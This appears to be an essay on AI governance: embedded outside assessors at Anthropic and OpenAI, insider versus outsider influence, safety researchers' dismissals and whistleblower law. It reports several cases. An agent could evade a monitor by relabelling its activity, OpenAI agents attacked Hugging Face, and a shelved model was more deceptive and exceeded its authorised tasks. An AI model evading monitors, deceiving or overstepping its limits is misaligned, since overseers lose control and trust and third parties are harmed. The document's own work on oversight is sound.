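In an embedded assessment, outsiders work at the developer, usually in its offices, with access much like that of its own risk staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the only practical way to examine some safeguards. It cites a flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March 2026. One monitoring system covered only activity labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to give its activity a different label. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

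Working on site can also protect secrets, because the material stays on the company's computers. Developers have some reason to worry about outsiders' security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues add detailed terms to the earlier proposals for audits. They recommend that:

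- assessors see what the company's own risk staff can see, and get a reason for any refusal;
- they stay continuously and investigate serious incidents as they happen;
- they publish a detailed report at least every three months;
- the company can redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the assessors state whether any redaction affects their conclusions;
- a named senior employee is accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems go to the board or another oversight body.

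They would also like assessors to report the worst unresolved cases to a government agency. They accept that this may be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary, since a company can decline to host anyone who might report it.

Practice has developed quickly, but the terms still vary.

| Assessment in 2026 | Team and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | METR published its findings, with some redactions |
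| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published in October | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring for misaligned internal agents | METR published its findings |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic's models and safety practices | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |

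The July investigation shows how much outside investigators depend on their agreement with the developer. OpenAI initially allowed two days on its premises, then let the investigators return twice because the first data had gaps. It also supplied computing that they valued at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise.

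That statement covers what OpenAI removed from the report, but the agreed scope probably kept more out of it. Wijk and colleagues analysed almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July, so their report left out the earlier warning signs and the agents' continued access to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not vouch for it.

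Anthropic's newer arrangement is broader. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Anthropic interprets "sensitive" broadly, the right to redact could become a partial veto, so it matters whether METR can tell readers that something important is missing.

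Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have failed badly in the past when they depended on a few large clients, as at Enron. Their level 3 would require funding from someone other than the company under audit.

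### Seats with formal power

Assessors have more effect if they report their findings to someone who can act on them. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

OpenAI's committee has the more direct power, because it can halt a release. Under the agreement with California's Attorney General, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the board of the business, though he could attend the business's board meetings as an observer and see its safety information. In November 2025, shortly after the agreement, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, so the public cannot easily tell whether it uses this power privately or approves every release.

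Anthropic's trustees choose directors and can replace those who ignore danger, but they cannot order a delay or instruct staff themselves. They choose their own successors, which protects them from management. They first used their power in May 2024, when they appointed Jay Kreps, a technology executive, to the board. Appointing good directors takes time, so the trustees are better placed to influence the company's general direction than to stop a particular test.

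Open Philanthropy, a funder, gained a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, when it gave OpenAI a grant of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, held the seat until 2021, when he left after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year but did not formally represent the funder.

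In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that judged OpenAI's approach to releasing models less favourably than Anthropic's. Sam Altman objected and, according to Toner, then tried to get her removed from the board. In November she and three other directors dismissed him, and she lost her seat when he returned. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which suggests that directors may see little of what management does not volunteer.

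The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but not enough support to make the dismissal last. They gave the public few specific reasons, so few outsiders defended the decision when employees and investors opposed it. A funder would struggle to repeat the arrangement today, because $30 million is a tiny sum to a large developer. The grant gave safety-minded outsiders a place on the board when OpenAI was small, but there is little sign that it made the company more cautious in the long run.

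### Terms to settle before accepting a role

An adviser or assessor has most bargaining power before the company announces the appointment, so they should get the main terms in writing first.

The agreement should name the systems, documents and staff the outsider needs access to for the question they have agreed to answer, and set a deadline for the company to respond to further requests. The most useful addition is a right to tell the public that the company refused a request, even if the outsider cannot describe the material. Readers will then know to trust the findings less if the company later restricts access.

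The assessor should have the final say over their own conclusions. The company can reasonably have some time, such as two weeks, to correct factual errors and request redactions for security, privacy or trade secrets. Some companies may want an exit clause that lets them stop publication altogether. Charnock and colleagues think such a clause could encourage companies to take part, but it also lets them suppress the most important findings. An assessor who accepts one should insist that the public still learns that the assessment took place. The agreement should also stop the company from citing the assessor's involvement as approval of anything the assessor did not examine.

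An assessor's payment should never depend on the findings, and the assessor should not own shares in the company. METR can refuse payment for assessments because it is funded by donors, who committed about $71 million in new funding in the six months to August 2026. Few independent researchers have that choice. If they need a fee, the best option is a fixed sum from a third party, followed by a fixed sum from the company that they disclose. A waiting period before they can take a job at the company would make it harder to reward favorable findings with a job offer.

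Assessors also need legal protection. The company should promise not to sue them for testing within the agreed scope, and the confidentiality terms should leave them free to report wrongdoing to the authorities. A court may still be able to order assessors to hand over their notes.

Finally, the person should decide in advance what would make them resign publicly, because they will then be less likely to keep finding reasons to stay. Possible triggers include the company releasing a model before a promised review is complete, refusing essential evidence, or misdescribing the person's work. The agreement should let them announce that they have left and which trigger applied, without revealing secrets, and should not forbid them to criticise the company. Resigning gives up all future access, so they should save it for something serious.

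### Whether these roles mainly lend companies credibility

A company can advertise its outside assessors while ignoring what they find. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

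Joe Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR in August 2026 shows how small this field is. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He thinks politicians are unlikely to restrain AI development while nobody outside can see what the companies are doing, and that somebody has to show that independent checks are possible. This is one of the better replies to the objection that outsiders shouldn't work on a company's terms. If they all refused, the public would have only the company's account.

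That reply is persuasive when the outsiders publish something the company had not. Wijk and colleagues corrected OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and California later used their figures in its complaint. METR found that a bug had stopped Anthropic from monitoring some of the agents that its other agents had started, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. An adviser who publishes nothing has no such defence, because outsiders can see only that the company has an adviser.

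Assessors have a weaker record of influencing large decisions, with no well-documented case of an outside tester or assessor stopping a release. A company has good reason to fix a bug that someone finds for free, but it may be less willing to pause a profitable model when an assessor concludes that it should.

Gyges's point about revocable access is the hardest to answer. In the essay that committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Dario Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. American nuclear plants each have at least two resident inspectors, so a team of six is not absurdly small, but those inspectors have a legal right to be there. METR's team can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, and that permission will be least reliable when the team has something damaging to report. Legislators could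 remove the problem by giving qualified assessors a right of access, as the draft SAFE AI Act would for government evaluators.

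## Whether outsiders or insiders are better placed to act

Embedded assessors can examine a developer's systems for as long as the company lets them. The company's employees work on those systems every day, and a few can stop a test themselves. In autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, people worried about AI argued over whether to take or keep jobs at AI developers.

*The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) distinguishes two ways to influence a company. The inside game means working with people in the company, building trust and looking for compromises, while the outside game means putting pressure on it, for example by building political support for regulation. Someone who joins a safety team is playing the inside game, someone who sues is playing the outside game, and an invited assessor is somewhere in between.

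### Reasons to leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. He gave up his equity to leave, and told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

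Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while keeping their jobs. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that one of them, Anthropic's alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. An employee who raised the same worry only with a manager would have reached far fewer people.

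A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, appealed directly to researchers at the companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. Each company argues that it must keep going because a rival, or China, would otherwise build more advanced AI first. Bengio rejects this because he believes that no company, and neither the US nor China, is ready to build it safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, so he asks employees who prioritize safety to leave.

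Bengio suggests that people who leave AI developers could do useful work at one of the few organisations that answer to no shareholders. These include LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October. He has an interest in recruiting for LawZero, but its funding weakens the objection that serious technical work on safety is possible only at a frontier developer.

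Benton had a more specific reason for moving from Anthropic to METR. He thinks that even holding AI progress to its current pace could be a win, and that engineers can build the means to do it. He thinks legal protection from antitrust claims is still missing, as is political will, which he doesn't expect until the public can see the most advanced systems. Someone who has worked at a developer knows better than most what to ask for, and Benton wants the companies to disclose how fast their models are gaining capabilities, how close they are to AI that improves itself, and near misses as well as serious incidents.

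Other experts never join the AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that as these companies hire professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what they build.

### Reasons to stay

An employee can influence a decision before the company makes it. The OpenAI shift that saw June's alert let the agents' run continue, and the attack came two weeks later. A more worried person on that shift might have prevented it. No regulator, court or campaigner had the chance, because none of them knew about the alert.

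Staff can also change a company's politics. Top AI researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how this scarcity gives them leverage over executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to a political backlash, so staff may deserve only part of the credit.

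Another argument for staying is that workable safety standards are much harder to write from outside. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued this in a comment on *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022). He thought outsiders know less about a developer's constraints and about which standards several companies could agree on. Another commenter, LawrenceC, added that outside critiques often failed because they didn't address what the companies were doing, or appeared where few employees would read them.

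Independent experts have since drafted the EU's Code of Practice, so outsiders can write standards that most large developers accept. The developers helped them, which fits Shah's view, since he allowed that someone could do this work outside a company if they communicated a lot with its safety team. His argument is therefore a good reason for outsiders to keep in contact with employees, but a weaker reason to take a job at a company.

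In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) gives a longer-term reason for wanting safety-minded people at the leading companies. He compares two plans. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, ideally for decades. Plan C, a fallback in case the race continues, is for companies that care about alignment (making AI act on human values and intentions) to get as far ahead of the others as possible. On the brink of superintelligence, they would stop and use their most advanced models for alignment research. They would release the result just before a less careful rival caught up, so a company with a six-month lead would have about six months for this research.

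Alexander uses "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals don't, and that safety-minded employees should quit. He supports working for a global pause, but objects to sacrificing Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of getting one. Plan C needs strong alignment teams at the leading companies, and mass resignations would weaken those teams.

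Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a cruder call to win the race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side conclude they should hurry to build something dangerous. He prefers to judge a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it, and if every developer followed this one, they would race each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone. He also thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it may seem.

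Plan C requires a company to stop when it would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic's record gives some grounds for doubting that a company would do this. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and cited competition as a reason. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models that September, but only for about six days.

### Combining pressure with cooperation

Douglas would like to see a mixture of both approaches, but thinks incentives pull too many people inwards. Jobs at developers carry money and status, and so does being on good terms with them. He gives several examples:

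- Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, once paid for a seat on OpenAI's board but has never directly funded campaigns for a pause;
- its chief executive left to join Anthropic;
- some people reportedly apply for safety fellowships mainly as a quick route to a job at a developer;
- junior researchers hold back criticism of the companies.

Some of these are Douglas's impressions or things he has heard, so they don't measure the size of the imbalance. An imbalance in that direction is plausible, though, and he expects donations from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation to increase it.

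Outside pressure can also help safety-minded staff win arguments. An employee who wants another week of tests has a stronger case if an attorney general may later ask for the results. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Researchers' threats to leave are more credible when they could work for regulators, assessors or nonprofits instead.

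The investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed both outsiders and insiders. METR and Redwood Research were independent enough to correct OpenAI's account, but they relied on OpenAI staff for access and explanations. Their technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed about five weeks after they published their report.

### Who finds out about a breach

Employees usually see the evidence first, as an internal team at OpenAI did in May. Staff can also follow slower changes. Korbak studied why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Outsiders cannot investigate a decline like that without access to the models and their full reasoning.

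Insiders' advantage may grow. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that opposes working at frontier developers, describes and rejects the argument that as companies use more unreleased models internally, outsiders will find it harder to tell when one becomes dangerous, so somebody inside must be able to raise the alarm. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays a November Axios report that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe it would be safe to release their strongest internal models. The public found out because more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside the companies talked to a reporter.

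Employees can see the evidence and still misread it, as OpenAI's responders did before they restarted the tests in early July. Outsiders may be more likely to notice a broken public promise. The Midas Project based its allegation that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing on published documents, which anyone could have compared.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

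This case is some of the best evidence that insiders are better placed to act. SB 53 gives California no power to block a release, and the European Commission could have kept the model off the EU market only if it had known about a problem. OpenAI's staff had the results and could act on them before anyone outside used the model.

However, OpenAI decided to scrap the model two months after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, when 15 states had demanded its records and California was investigating. It may have been less strict without that pressure. Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer, an AI policy publication, that scrapping the model looked like a good decision but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. A company that sets its own standard can lower it when a rival gets ahead. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

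Shelving a model also doesn't stop a company from using it internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release. According to Parekh, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all. Keeping the models internal would protect the public from their misuse, but outsiders would have even less chance to examine them.

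Employees have found it harder to slow development than to stop a release. More than 1,000 people, including 394 OpenAI employees, backed Pacing the Frontier, a petition to slow improvements in AI's capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for this. But *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) points out that the companies kept releasing models that appeared to beat their previous best, and concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risk. That conclusion goes too far, because some of the warnings come from employees who could lose money or their jobs by giving them. Still, the petition is weak evidence of what staff can achieve, because it showed executives how many employees were worried but couldn't bind the companies to a slower pace.

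### How pay and loyalty affect judgement

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about working at frontier developers, argues that employees find it hard to think clearly about safety when they work long hours among people on similar pay. It adds that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. On this view, a sincere employee could do good work and still make the company more dangerous by making it look responsible.

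Bengio admits to a similar bias. For years he minimised colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He spent most of his career at a university, so attachment to the work can distort judgement even without a developer's salary. In a TIME interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described something closer to resignation among colleagues, who had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

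Equity gives employees a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly, and companies can also use it to keep them quiet. Until 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported on them.

Even so, pay doesn't determine what everyone says. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while publicly warning of extinction, and Benton, whom he used to manage, is sure the warnings are sincere. A researcher who has already made a fortune can also afford to resign.

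Outsiders have biases too. Those who hope for a job or a grant may soften their criticism, and campaigners who depend on public attention may exaggerate. Outsiders' findings therefore deserve more trust if others can check the evidence, for example when a watchdog publishes the text it relied on.

### Whether a replacement would be less careful

Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people might take their places if they left. The benefit of staying is how much more an employee would accomplish than the likely replacement. If the employee would catch three of ten serious problems and the replacement would catch two, the company catches one more problem if the employee stays.

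The argument for a careful employee staying at an AI company depends on their job. Someone who mainly works on making models more capable can slow the company by leaving, because such people are scarce. It matters less whether their replacement is careful, since being careful isn't the main part of the job. The argument for staying is much stronger for someone who decides which tests a model must pass.

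*assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay written after the Hugging Face attack, makes a similar distinction, arguing that doing the kind of safety work companies already do usually changes little, while policy advocacy and more ambitious safety research can change more. But it also argues that companies' safety jobs should go to people who care about catastrophic risks. Others might aim for good scores on the company's metrics and hide a problem without fixing it, which could produce a deceptive model.

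Employees who stay to use their influence later may have less of it by then. *ai safety has 12 months left* argues that developers will care less about pleasing researchers as AI does more of the work and as the companies answer to public shareholders, which Anthropic already does. According to Curi, top researchers still had considerable leverage in October, so this loss of influence is a forecast, but it is a reason not to postpone a difficult demand for years.

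Staff don't always use their leverage for safety, either. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to help Sam Altman return to the company after the board had dismissed him.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition then popularised. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

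OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

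Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | What the dispute concerns | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communication with METR, which he says OpenAI gave as the reason | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and understood that senior leaders supported the work |
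| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

They also deny leaking information for a news article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

OpenAI has published no evidence for its account, and the letter comes from people with an obvious interest in defending themselves, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has good reason to protect security details, even from a friendly assessor. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee can lose his job over how he helped an outside investigation that the company had agreed to.

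Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because it could show when an employee had broken them. The three also ask OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for limiting METR's access, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

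Developers can limit what employees disclose without firing anyone. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that the process affected which projects people were willing to start. Outsiders who rely on a company's published research may therefore never learn what its staff chose not to study.

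A developer cannot fire an outsider, but it can end an assessor's access or use a lawsuit to demand a critic's records. OpenAI demanded records this way from the Midas Project and Encode.

### What the law lets insiders disclose

Employees normally owe their company confidentiality. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but each law covers only certain people, subjects and recipients. An employee who gives a document to someone the law doesn't cover may have no protection, even if the document's subject is covered.

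SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors at least quarterly.

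An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask for an injunction. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal costs if it loses.

California's whistleblower protections for AI workers have large gaps. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package server and notices AI agents leaving notes there might not qualify, and a contractor would not. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected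 lawbreaking to the government, but it helps little if the dangerous conduct is legal.

SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, watchdogs or assessors such as METR. Korbak was probably a covered employee, but the law doesn't list METR as a recipient. His best legal argument might be that he was doing his job, not whistleblowing. Coxon no longer had an employer who could dismiss him. Someone who resigns can give an opinion about the dangers without disclosing secrets, but resigning doesn't entitle them to publish internal test results.

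Anthropic's staff gained another protected way to report concerns when the company listed its shares. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. This could cover an employee who reports that the company misled investors about its safeguards, even if that employee has no responsibility for risk.

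The EU protects more people. Since August 2026 its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They can report to an authority without telling the company first. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

Unlike SB 53, the Directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. They normally have to report to an authority first and wait, usually for three months, to see whether it takes appropriate action. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. An employee who saw AI agents preparing to attack another company could make a good case for not waiting.

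But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and the AI Act's research exemption may make a dangerous internal test lawful. The employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within the rules, but few researchers will want to rely on their own reading of a disputed exemption. Most people who know about frontier models also work outside the EU. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco or London probably could not use the Directive, because it works through the national laws of EU countries.

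### Choosing where to act

The best position depends mostly on whether a person can change a particular decision.

| Position | Action that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who controls tests, alerts or releases | Stay, and stop or delay unsafe work | Executives can overrule or dismiss the employee |
| Safety researcher whose findings no longer change anything | Move to an assessor, regulator or nonprofit | Loses access to internal evidence |
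| Employee who mainly makes models more capable | Join other staff in making demands, and leave if the company refuses | The company may find a replacement |
| Former employee | Explain how the company works to the public, legislators and enforcers | Knowledge goes out of date, and secrets stay confidential |
| Public enforcer or claimant | Demand records and ask for binding orders | Often acts after the harm |
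| Watchdog or campaigner | Check public promises and build support for laws | Has no right to internal records |

Someone who stays at a company to influence it should be able to name decisions they changed. A researcher who has raised the same concern three times, and seen the company launch on schedule each time, may not have any influence. The researcher can leave quietly, but leaving with a public explanation gives lawmakers and the remaining staff information they can use. A lawyer should check the explanation before it's published.

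Douglas's argument gives people who have never worked at a developer a reason to consider working from outside the companies first, since money and status already draw people inside. Funders could make this choice easier by paying for watchdogs, public-interest lawyers and independent researchers who don't need the companies' goodwill.

Employees can also help outsiders without leaking anything. They can press their company to write precise commitments, record a risk tier before every launch, keep the logs of its tests and give assessors a right to publish. If the company later breaks a promise, an enforcer can point to a clear duty and demand the records.
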